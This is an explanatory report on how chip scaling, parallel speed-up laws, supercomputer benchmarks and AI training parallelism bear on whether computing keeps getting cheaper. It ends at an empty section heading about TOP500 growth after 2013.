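# Can parallel supercomputing keep making compute cheaper as Moore's law slows?

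## What used to make computing cheaper, and what stopped?

Computing power became cheaper for decades, and engineers now disagree about whether that will continue. The answer bears on the claim that computing power will rise so fast that a successor will soon replace each AGI-capable system, meaning hardware and software that together can do most intellectual work at human level.

"Supersede" can mean that a more powerful system overtakes the old one, that a cheaper system matches it, or that its owner retires it because it is no longer worth the cost of running. Hardware affects all three, and the way it improves changed sharply in the mid-2000s. Until then, transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip, became smaller, faster and cheaper with each generation, and each one used less energy every time it switched. Since then, computing power has grown mainly by running more processors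 side by side.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, described a manufacturing trade-off in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components. A factory makes all of them together, in a process that the roboticist Brooks compares to printing in *The End of Moore’s Law*. Adding components to a simple circuit therefore costs almost nothing, and the cost per component falls. Past the most economical size at any given time, though, so many finished circuits contain a defect that the cost per working component rises again.

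In 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore saw that this number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to manufacture, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this forecast on only five data points, and Brooks points out that the earliest, for 1959, represents a single component from before integrated circuits existed. The forecast still held. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and "Moore's law" now usually means that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per transistor, doubles about every two years.

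Geometry explains why the trend could run for so long. To fit twice as many components into the same area, a manufacturer has to shrink each side of a component to about 71% of its former length. Brooks calculates that after 25 such steps, the factory has to make features about 5,800 times smaller, which is hard, but the chip holds over 33 million times as many components.

Moore's law covers the number of components on a chip and their cost, but not how fast the transistors switch or how much power they draw. Moore thought a chip with tens of thousands of components would not overheat, because a smaller circuit can run faster at the same power per unit area. Nine years later, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the exact rules for how speed and power change as transistors shrink, which engineers call Dennard scaling.

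### One generation of Dennard scaling

Under the scaling rules, a designer shrinks every dimension of the transistor, and its operating voltage, by the same factor. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives a typical factor of 1.4 per generation, which reduces lengths and voltages to about 0.7 of their old values.

Each transistor then takes up about half its old area (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit on a chip of about the same size and cost. Each one also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock, the signal that sets the pace of its operations, can run 1.4 times as fast.

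The energy needed for each switch falls even faster. A chip spends most of its energy charging and discharging its own wiring, and the amount is proportional to the wiring's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Shorter wires reduce capacitance to 0.7 times its previous value. Voltage also falls to 0.7 times its previous value, so its square falls to about 0.5. Each switch therefore uses about 0.35 times as much energy as before. Transistors switch 1.4 times as often, so each one draws about half the power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so power per unit of area stays the same.

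An appendix to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) condenses this into one formula:

power per unit area = transistors per unit area × capacitance × clock frequency × voltage²

The first column of figures below shows the classic case. The other two use the same formula with a fixed voltage, one with clock speed still rising and the other with clock speed held constant.

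| Change in one generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Energy per switching event | × 0.35 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

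In the classic case, each chip generation gave buyers about 2.8 times as many switching events per second for the same price and electricity bill. If the voltage stayed fixed while the clock kept rising, the heat from each square millimetre would increase 32-fold over five generations.

For this reason, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the programming blog Shape of Code, treats Dennard scaling as a precondition for decades of Moore's law, because without it a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. This is true if the clock speed keeps rising. The right-hand column shows what happens when the clock speed is held constant, as the industry later chose to do. Heat still rises, but slowly enough that better design can offset some of the increase, and designers can also leave parts of the chip idle.

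### Why the voltage stopped falling

The industry never followed Dennard's rules exactly. Chipmakers kept supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that supply voltages in CMOS, the standard type of chip circuit, began to fall in proportion to feature size in the mid-1990s. The ratio was about 10 volts per micrometre, so chips with half-micrometre features ran at 5 volts and chips with 130-nanometre features ran at 1.3 volts. From the 130-nanometre generation on, voltages fell slowly, if at all.

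The cause is leakage, the small current that a transistor passes even when it is switched off. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below that threshold, an energy barrier blocks most electrons, but heat gives electrons a range of energies, so a few always have enough to cross.

Leakage depends very steeply on the height of the barrier. At room temperature, according to the National Research Council, it falls by slightly less than a factor of three for every 26 millivolts added to the threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts therefore multiplies the leakage by almost fifty. The 26-millivolt figure depends on the temperature and the charge of the electron, so making the transistor smaller doesn't change it.

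A chip maker could save energy by cutting the supply voltage and leaving the threshold alone, but the transistors would slow down, because their speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that the best settings for a simple circuit with 90-nanometre features were a threshold of 0.18 volts at a 1-volt supply. If the old rule of 10 volts per micrometre had continued down to 20-nanometre features, the supply would have been 0.2 volts, barely enough to turn on a transistor with that threshold.

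Designers now tune the supply voltage and the threshold voltage against each other. Horowitz and colleagues report that the best compromise lets leakage power reach about 30% of the power the chip spends on switching. Leakage in a modern chip is therefore largely deliberate. A higher threshold would stop most of it, but the chip would then need a higher supply voltage to run at the same speed and would use more power overall.

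### The end of rising clock speeds

Besides leakage, another reason clock speeds levelled off so abruptly was that chip designers had been raising them faster than Dennard's rules allowed. They did this by splitting the work into smaller steps so that less had to happen in each tick. A tick lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–04, a gate being a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation. Clock frequency roughly doubled with each generation, whereas smaller transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that this increased power per unit area thirtyfold.

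The National Research Council found that the performance of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, a total increase of more than 600 times. But processors have to be cooled, and the Council puts the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per chip. By the early 2000s, processors were getting close to that limit.

*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) described the stall in clock speeds as it happened. Intel's chips had reached 2 GHz (two billion ticks a second) in August 2001, and on the earlier trend 10 GHz chips should have arrived by early 2005. The fastest on sale at the end of 2004 ran at about 3.4 GHz. Intel had postponed a 4 GHz chip that summer and cancelled it in the autumn. Sutter's chart of Intel's products shows that transistor counts kept climbing as before. Clock speeds have stayed roughly level ever since.

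### Many cores, then specialised chips

Chip makers still had twice as many transistors in each generation, but making one processor more elaborate was a poor use of them. Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb at Intel, held that doubling a processor's hardware raised its performance by only about 50%. Power use rose faster than performance. After adjusting for improvements in manufacturing, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 from over a decade earlier, but it drew 23 times the power and used about four times as much energy per instruction.

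Reversing that trade-off is the reason to build multicore chips, which contain several complete processors, or cores. Suppose two cores running at half speed replace one running at full speed. Together they do the same work, but each can run at a lower voltage because it is slower. Power depends on the square of the voltage, so if the voltage drops by 20%, the pair uses 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the original power. Horowitz and colleagues note that distributing the work and collecting the results also takes some energy, though usually a modest amount.

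A faster clock speeds up every program, but an article in ACM Queue explained in 2005 that a second core helps only programs that can do several things at once, and few programs could at the time. Sutter warned that even for those programs, two 3 GHz cores deliver less than one 6 GHz core would, because the cores have to coordinate and sometimes wait for each other.

In *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, the computer scientist and Alphabet chairman John Hennessy (2019) put the gain in microprocessor performance at 1.4 times a year for over forty years, about a millionfold in all. Clock rates rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz over that time, a more than thousandfold increase that required no work from programmers. The move from one core to 32 contributed at most a factor of 32, and only for programs that could keep 32 cores busy. In later slides, Hennessy (2020) described the "easy"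 multicore era as over as well.

Multicore chips also reach the power limit eventually, because their voltage has stopped falling too. The National Research Council expected this to happen within a few years of 2011 and saw more promise in circuits built for one kind of task. A general-purpose processor can use several times as much energy to fetch and schedule an instruction as to do the arithmetic itself. A chip that performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once fetches and schedules the instruction only once for the whole batch.

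People had tried specialised computers long before. Brooks recalls the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, unconventional designs that grew out of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Both failed commercially because ordinary processors improved so fast that they soon overtook them. The exception he gives is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which survived because video games needed more performance than ordinary processors could provide. Once ordinary processors stopped improving so quickly, a specialised design could keep its lead long enough to repay its cost. By the end of the 2010s, Hennessy and Patterson listed domain-specific hardware first among the innovations that would lead the field in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*.

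### Four separate trends

"Moore's law is dead" and "Moore's law is alive" can both be fair descriptions, depending on which quantity the speaker has in mind.

Density, the number of transistors per unit of area, kept rising after 2004, but clock speed did not. The energy needed for each operation still falls when voltage is fixed, but more slowly. In the table above, it falls to 0.7 times its previous value with each generation, where it used to fall to 0.35. The evidence on cost per transistor, which was Moore's own subject, is disputed; the magazine Asterisk dates the last decrease to 2011.

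In practice, energy and cost are hard to separate. If a machine's speed rises faster than its energy per operation falls, it draws more power, and its owner has to pay for the power supply and cooling as well as the electricity. The National Research Council warned that these expenses could come to exceed the price of the hardware. If they did, cheaper transistors would do little to reduce the total cost.

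### Units and terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A petaflop per second is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and an exaflop per second is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Such figures mean little without the number format, which is how many bits the machine uses to store each number. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits. AI models can use 16, 8 or sometimes 4, and a 16-bit multiplication takes less than a third of the energy of a 32-bit one. Halving the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a typical AI chip can do per second, so part of a large advertised gain in FLOP/s may come from lower precision.

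An AI chip is a processor that performs many operations in parallel on matrices, the grids of numbers that AI models use in their calculations. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. A supercomputer links thousands of processors through a fast network so they can work on a single job. An AI supercomputer is a group of AI chips on one campus, with links good enough for them to train one model together.

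Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. A chip that costs $25,000 and runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s provides 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If its successor is twice as fast but costs twice as much, price-performance is unchanged.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. This is a single job that can occupy a whole supercomputer for months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but requests keep coming, and many small groups of chips can share the work. Training costs determine how expensive it is to produce a rival system, while running costs determine whether an old system is still worth the electricity it uses.

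Asterisk calculates training compute by multiplying the length of the run, the number of processors, the peak speed of each, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the job achieves. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that wants ten times as much can wait for better chips or buy 100,000 of the same ones. Buying more chips requires a larger budget but no progress in hardware. It yields slightly less than ten times the compute, because utilisation, which Asterisk puts at 30% to 75% at best, tends to fall as the number of processors grows and they spend more of their time sending data to one another.

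## How much faster does a job run when processors are added?

Ten times as many processors can make a job run nearly ten times as fast, or hardly any faster. The speedup depends on how much of the work has to happen in a fixed order and how much data the processors have to move.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the classic case against parallel machines. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not speed it up. Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might halve the share but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third. On those figures, housekeeping alone would limit any machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

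His paper contains no equations. Others later turned the argument into the formula that engineers call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

N is the number of processors, and s is the serial share, the fraction of the job's single-processor running time spent on steps that can't be split among processors.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 1% of it is serial. That one hour of work must run on a single processor, but the other 99 can be shared. With 100 processors, the shared part takes 0.99 hours and the whole job 1.99 hours, a speed-up of about 50. With 10,000 processors, the shared part takes about 36 seconds, but the serial part still takes an hour, so the speed-up is only about 99. The owner has bought a hundred times as many processors to cut the run from about two hours to about one, and the processors are idle about 99% of the time.

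Amdahl also estimated that two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one and did 1.8 times the work, so performance per unit of hardware fell by about a fifth. Price data from the time suggested that spending twice as much on one larger processor bought four times the performance. Parallel computing was therefore a poor purchase as long as buyers could get a much faster single processor instead. They mostly haven't been able to since clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s.

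### Gustafson's reply

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to break the law. At Sandia National Laboratories in the US, a machine with 1,024 processors had run three physics simulations 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times as fast as one processor would have. The programs had serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, and Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up for such programs to between about 200 and 110 times.

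Gustafson's explanation was that people outside academic research almost never run the same problem on a bigger machine. They use a finer grid or more time steps, and enlarge the problem until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program and other serial chores take about as long as before, while the parallel work grows with the number of processors. He credited his colleague E. Barsis with the formula:

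scaled speed-up = N + (1 − N) × s′

Here s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. The table compares the two formulas for a serial share of 1%.

| | 100 processors | 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl: the same job, finished sooner | 50.3 | 99.0 |
| Gustafson: a larger job in the same time | 99.0 | 9,900 |

The 1% means different things in the two rows. A job that spends 1% of its time on serial work when run on 10,000 processors would spend only about 0.0001% of its time on it when run on one. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives 9,900. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, concluded that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from a misunderstanding. The buyer still gets something different in each case. As lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU point out, a speed-up of x means either the same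 work in 1/x of the time or x times the work in the same time.

AI training mostly follows Gustafson's pattern. A developer with ten times as many chips normally trains a larger model on more data rather than retraining the old model in a tenth of the time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes training runs will last two to nine months.

Amdahl's law applies when the task is fixed and someone needs it done sooner. If a forecast takes four hours to compute and a pilot needs the same forecast in ten minutes, adding processors can achieve that only if very little of the calculation is serial. A deadline alone doesn't make the law apply. A weather service that has four hours every night can use a larger machine to produce a more detailed forecast in that time.

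Predictions that parallel machines were close to their limit have so far been too pessimistic. Végh (2018), in *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on*, applied Amdahl's reasoning to entire supercomputers. His serial work included the time a signal takes to cross the machine room and the time one processor needs to start all the others. He estimated that the largest possible speed-up would level off at around 10 million and that conventional designs could improve only marginally. By June 2026, five machines had passed an exaflop per second, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest scientific supercomputers. Putting the score of the leader, China's LineShine, into Végh's formula gives a largest possible speed-up of about 56 million.

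### Peak speed and useful speed

Both formulas leave out the time that processors spend waiting for data, which in many scientific programs is most of the time.

TOP500 ranks supercomputers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a large, dense system of linear equations, in which every equation can involve every unknown. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reaches 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL, or 64% of its theoretical peak. High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG) solves a sparse system, in which each unknown depends on only a few neighbours, as in many physical simulations. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists El Capitan at 17.41 petaflop/s, about 1% of its HPL result.

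| Machine | Theoretical peak (petaflop/s) | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

The HPCG developers explain the gap by counting operations. When the size of an HPL problem doubles, the arithmetic grows eightfold but memory reads and writes grow only fourfold. A processor can therefore fetch a number once and use it many times. In HPCG, arithmetic and memory traffic grow at the same rate, so the processor has to keep going back to memory. Each processor also has to exchange data with 26 neighbours on average, and the whole machine repeatedly has to add up contributions from every processor.

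Memory is much slower than arithmetic. Jack Dongarra, who helped create both the TOP500 list and HPCG, told The Next Platform in 2015 that fetching data from main memory took 167 clock cycles, long enough for a processor to do well over 2,000 operations. He expected the imbalance to shrink once manufacturers placed stacked memory right beside the processor. El Capitan's processors have such memory, but its HPL score is still about 100 times its HPCG score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, has about a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but almost matches it on HPCG, so the gap depends partly on what designers chose to spend money on.

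Dongarra and Heroux (2013) proposed the HPCG benchmark in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*. They warned that the quickest route to an exaflop on the HPL benchmark might produce a machine that was "very unattractive for our real applications". In the early 1990s, HPL rankings had closely matched rankings on real programs. By 2012 the leader was Titan, a US machine that did all of its HPL arithmetic on GPUs. But scientific programs newly moved to Titan typically ran on its ordinary processors and used the GPUs only for selected parts. Neither benchmark represents a typical program. The HPCG developers treat HPL as an optimistic target and HPCG as a lower bound for many applications.

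Training an AI model is much closer to HPL, because nearly all the work is multiplying dense matrices. But the matrices have to be large enough to keep the chips busy. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the minimum size for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that can multiply and add 10¹⁵ pairs of 8-bit numbers a second but can move only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory. The chip therefore has to do about 300 of these operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ operations and moves 3n² bytes, or n/3 operations per byte, so n has to be at least about 900. Spreading a given job over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller blocks. If the blocks become too small, the chips wait for memory, as they do in HPCG.

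### How developers split a training run

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training step starts with a batch of text, divided into short pieces called tokens. The text passes forward through the layers, and the model predicts each next token. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error. These values make up the gradient, which the software uses to adjust every parameter before the next step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways of dividing this work among chips.

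**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups work independently until the end of the step, when they have to add up their gradients so that all the copies make the same adjustment. Even the most efficient method requires each group to receive about two numbers per parameter. For Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023 with 180 billion parameters, each group receives about 360 billion numbers per step. This amount doesn't depend on how much text each group has processed, so a larger batch allows more useful computation for the same amount of communication.

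**Tensor parallelism** divides individual matrices among chips. Each chip holds one block of a matrix and calculates part of the result, and the chips must combine these parts before the next multiplication. This happens in every layer on the forward and backward passes, so a model with a hundred layers needs hundreds of exchanges where data parallelism needs one. Developers therefore usually keep it within a small group of chips with very fast links. In one example specification in the paper, eight chips in the same server exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second each, while chips in different servers exchange it at 50 gigabytes a second.

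**Pipeline parallelism** assigns different layers to different chips. The first chips process the text and pass their results to the next, as on an assembly line. Only these intermediate results have to travel, so the traffic is light, but chips at the end of the line have nothing to do until the first results arrive. If a batch goes through P stages in m portions, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

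idle share = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With ten stages and an undivided batch, chips are idle 90% of the time. Cutting the batch into 90 portions reduces the idle share to 9%. A newer schedule eliminates idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but it needs about twice as many portions as there are stages. Smaller portions mean smaller matrices, and each chip has to reread its parameters from memory for every portion.

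**Expert parallelism** works only for sparse models. Each layer of a sparse model has several alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to just one or a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so intermediate results have to travel to the right chip, as in a pipeline.

Large training runs combine these methods because each becomes less efficient as it is scaled up. Falcon-180B's developers used 4,096 chips. They split the model's matrices across groups of 8 chips (tensor parallelism) and used data and pipeline parallelism to run 512 such groups. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that if network traffic were the only overhead, the best way to use 16 times as many chips on a dense (non-sparse) model would be to increase tensor parallelism fourfold and data and pipeline parallelism twofold each.

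### Why larger batches stop helping

A developer can add more copies of the model and give each one its own text, so that together they process a larger batch in each step. But a larger batch only gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, much as a larger opinion poll gives a more accurate estimate of the vote, and beyond a certain size the extra accuracy hardly matters.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018. The improvement from one step equals the largest possible improvement divided by (1 + B/b), where b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size, a measure of how noisy the estimate is. A batch of the critical size gives half of the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times larger gives 91%, so ten times the computing produces only 1.8 times the progress per step.

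The critical batch size grows as models improve, because a better model's remaining errors take more text to detect. How fast it grows is uncertain. One analysis's main assumption is that it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 1,000 times the compute can use a batch about three times as large. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found faster growth, roughly with the cube root, which would allow a batch ten times as large. But many of their models had trained on more text than is usual for their size, so the result may not apply to models trained on the usual amount.

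AI training departs from Gustafson's assumption that the serial part stays the same size. Under a common rule for allocating training compute, a developer with 1,000 times the compute trains a model with about 32 times as many parameters on about 32 times as much text. If the batch can grow only threefold, the run needs about ten times as many steps. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so each must take about a tenth of the time for the run to finish in the same three months.

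### How large a training run can become

Each step has a minimum duration because the layers within it also have to run in order, and every multiplication, however small, takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that minimum at about 4.5 microseconds on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. They allow another 4.5 microseconds for communication between chips, for a total of 9.

Their upper limit for a three-month run depends on how quickly each training step can finish. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 matrix multiplications in a row for each step, two forward and two backward per block. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter then gives a model with roughly 440 trillion parameters,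 which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. A larger run could not finish in three months, even with more chips.

Long before that point, chips start to spend a significant part of their time moving data. In the authors' simulations of dense models trained on H100s with 2024 network equipment, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest training run known at the time. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, they expected developers to reach this scale in about three years, towards the end of 2027, and the absolute limit in about seven.

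| Change from the 2024 baseline | Training compute at which efficiency starts to fall |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Links between all chips as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of the above | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Critical batch size grows as DeepSeek found | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The last row matters most because it requires no new hardware. Both limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so tripling the batch size raises them ninefold. The authors call the DeepSeek assumption "rather optimistic", but they say that researchers have paid little attention to the question. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limits, if they learned as well as deep ones. These figures are rough guides, because the authors give their simplified formulas a margin of one or two orders of magnitude.

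Some of their simplifications make the limits too generous. They assume that chips never fail, that sparse models divide tokens evenly among the experts, and mostly that the network's layout makes no difference. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling machine-learning hardware, treats layout as a separate constraint, because a job's communication pattern can require more bandwidth than the wiring between distant parts of a machine can supply.

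Passing the first limit makes training more expensive but doesn't stop it. When bandwidth is the limit, the authors expect utilisation to fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would do about five times as much useful work, so each useful operation would cost about twice as much. Delays are a harder limit, because adding chips doesn't increase the amount of useful work once delays dominate.

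Developers may well run out of money before parallel training reaches an absolute limit. At September 2024 rental prices of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost around a trillion dollars, and one of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP about $20 billion. Parallel training is therefore unlikely to reach that limit in the next few generations of models, but it may well become less efficient.

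### Failures and utilisation

In a conventional training run, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one faulty chip can hold up the rest. Developers therefore save the state of the model at intervals. After a failure, they replace the faulty part, load the last saved version and repeat the lost steps.

Larger machines lose more of their time to chip failures. If each chip fails once in five years on average, something breaks about every 26 minutes in a machine with 100,000 chips. If each failure leads to five minutes of repeated work and restarting, the machine loses roughly a sixth of its time. With a million chips, failures come less than three minutes apart, and a machine that recovered the same way would spend most of its time doing so. A machine that size must be able to keep running on the remaining chips while the faulty one is replaced. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph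 judge the problem at this scale "nontrivial but likely manageable", though they did not model it.

Failures, waiting for data and idle pipeline stages all reduce utilisation, which Asterisk put at 30% to 75% at best. Even HPL, which suits parallel machines unusually well, doesn't reach the theoretical peak. In the TOP500 list of June 2026, Microsoft's Eagle, which is built from H100s, achieves 66% of its peak, and the leading machines range from 51% for Aurora to 82% for Fugaku and Germany's JUPITER Booster. A training run is also slowed by memory limits and traffic that HPL largely avoids, so a forecast that multiplies the number of chips by their advertised speed will overstate training compute by a factor of about 1.3 to 3.

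### Training at more than one site

Developers may want to spread a run over several sites because one location may not be able to supply enough electricity. But distance makes some kinds of parallelism impractical. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, more than 500 times the 9-microsecond delay in the calculation above. Tensor parallelism would become extremely slow because it needs hundreds of exchanges per step.

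Data parallelism tolerates delay much better because the copies of the model exchange gradients only once per step. Falcon-180B's 4,096 chips took at least three and a half seconds for each step, so a few milliseconds of delay would hardly have mattered. The volume of data is a bigger problem. If a dozen sites had each trained a copy at that pace and exchanged gradients as 16-bit numbers, every site would have needed to receive roughly 1.5 terabits a second.

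*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests reserving the word "distributed" for runs that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, since every leading model now trains on many chips. In slides on the same work, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of such runs. Google had already trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but the number of sites and the distances between them are not public.

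According to AIgazine's *Decentralized AI training*, Nvidia reported that it trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96% of its baseline throughput. Nvidia was reporting on its own software, and two sites are a much easier case than a dozen.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The authors still expect companies to build sites of several gigawatts first.

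Other methods reduce the traffic itself. With DiLoCo, for example, each site takes many steps on its own copy of the model before the sites combine their changes. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods cut communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and adding more copies brings the same diminishing returns as using a larger batch. Training across several sites can therefore get around a shortage of power in one place, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps that must run one after another.

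### Many copies, but not much faster ones

Running a trained model is far easier to divide among processors than training one. Copies of the model that serve different users don't need to exchange gradients or wait for each other. Work that splits into completely independent parts is called "embarrassingly parallel", and it can use a very large number of processors, according to lecture notes from TU Delft. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and a chip failure affects only the users that chip was serving.

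A single copy of a language model is harder to speed up, because it writes one token at a time and each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips also have to read the model's parameters from memory. Stored as 8-bit numbers, Falcon-180B's parameters take up 180 gigabytes. Eight H100s together can read that much in about 7 milliseconds, which limits one stream of text to about 150 tokens a second.

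The chips have time to do far more arithmetic than one user needs. An H100 can do about 300 operations for every byte it reads, so one reading of the parameters can serve around 300 users at once, ignoring the memory each conversation takes up. This makes the service far cheaper per user, but no user gets an answer sooner.

Splitting the model over more chips speeds up a single stream at first, because each chip has less to read, but minimum delays eventually limit the speed. In the 100-block model above, each token passes through 200 multiplications in a row. At 9 microseconds each, they take 1.8 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 550 tokens a second even with unlimited chips. Software that guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass can exceed this limit when its guesses are right. Faster links would also help, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology similar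 to today's could cut delays by perhaps a factor of ten at most.

The owner of an AGI-capable system could therefore use more chips to run extra copies of it, or to train a larger successor, far more easily than to make one copy think faster. If many copies worked together on one project, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup. If a tenth of the work had to be done in order, perhaps because each experiment depended on the result of the last, a thousand copies would finish only about ten times as fast as one.

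## How fast have scientific supercomputers grown?

Scientific supercomputers provide the longest record of what parallel computing can deliver. *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking* (Strohmaier, 2021) traces it back to the late 1970s, when the fastest computer solved a standard set of equations at 14 million operations a second. By 2013 the top speed was 34 quadrillion operations a second (34 petaflop/s), more than two billion times higher. The number of processors grew about a millionfold over those 36 years, so faster processors and better algorithms together account for the remaining factor of a few thousand.

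The TOP500 list of supercomputers, which Erich Strohmaier helps organise, has appeared twice a year since June 1993. Performance growth on the list slowed sharply in 2013 and has not recovered. The cause matters for forecasting, but slower chip improvement and smaller purchases would look much the same in the rankings.

### What the list measures

Strohmaier and Hans Meuer, who founded the list, wanted to rank machines by results their owners had actually achieved, because manufacturers' estimates were often wildly optimistic and some machines did not work reliably. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) explain that they chose Linpack, of which HPL is a version, because it had by far the most published results. The main alternative covered no more than 40% of the systems they wanted to rank.

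To enter the list, an owner runs HPL in 64-bit arithmetic. The owner chooses the problem size, and larger problems give better scores. The score is the number of operations divided by the running time. The organisers calculate the number of operations from a fixed formula, and their rules bar shortcuts that would reduce that number, so the list shows progress in hardware but not in algorithms.

HPL exaggerates most machines' speed, as the much lower HPCG scores show, but it can still give the right growth rate. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the list with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding performance by a real scientific program. From 1993 to 2014, the leading HPL score grew by a factor of 1.89 a year and the prize winners' speed by 1.85. The winners' speed averaged about half the leading HPL score. These programs were among the best-tuned in the world,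 though, and other work has gained less. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, found that the best score on a benchmark that searches large networks of data rose 3.3-fold between 2018 and 2022, while the best HPL score rose 7.7-fold.

Analysts usually follow three series: the top machine's score, the last machine's score, and the total for all 500. The top score rises in jumps, sometimes years apart, when a government opens a new flagship. The last score reflects smaller, often commercial buyers. The total is smoother, but a few very large machines dominate it. In November 2026 the top ten supplied just over half of the total, up from 37% in June 2018.

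### Growth before and after 2013

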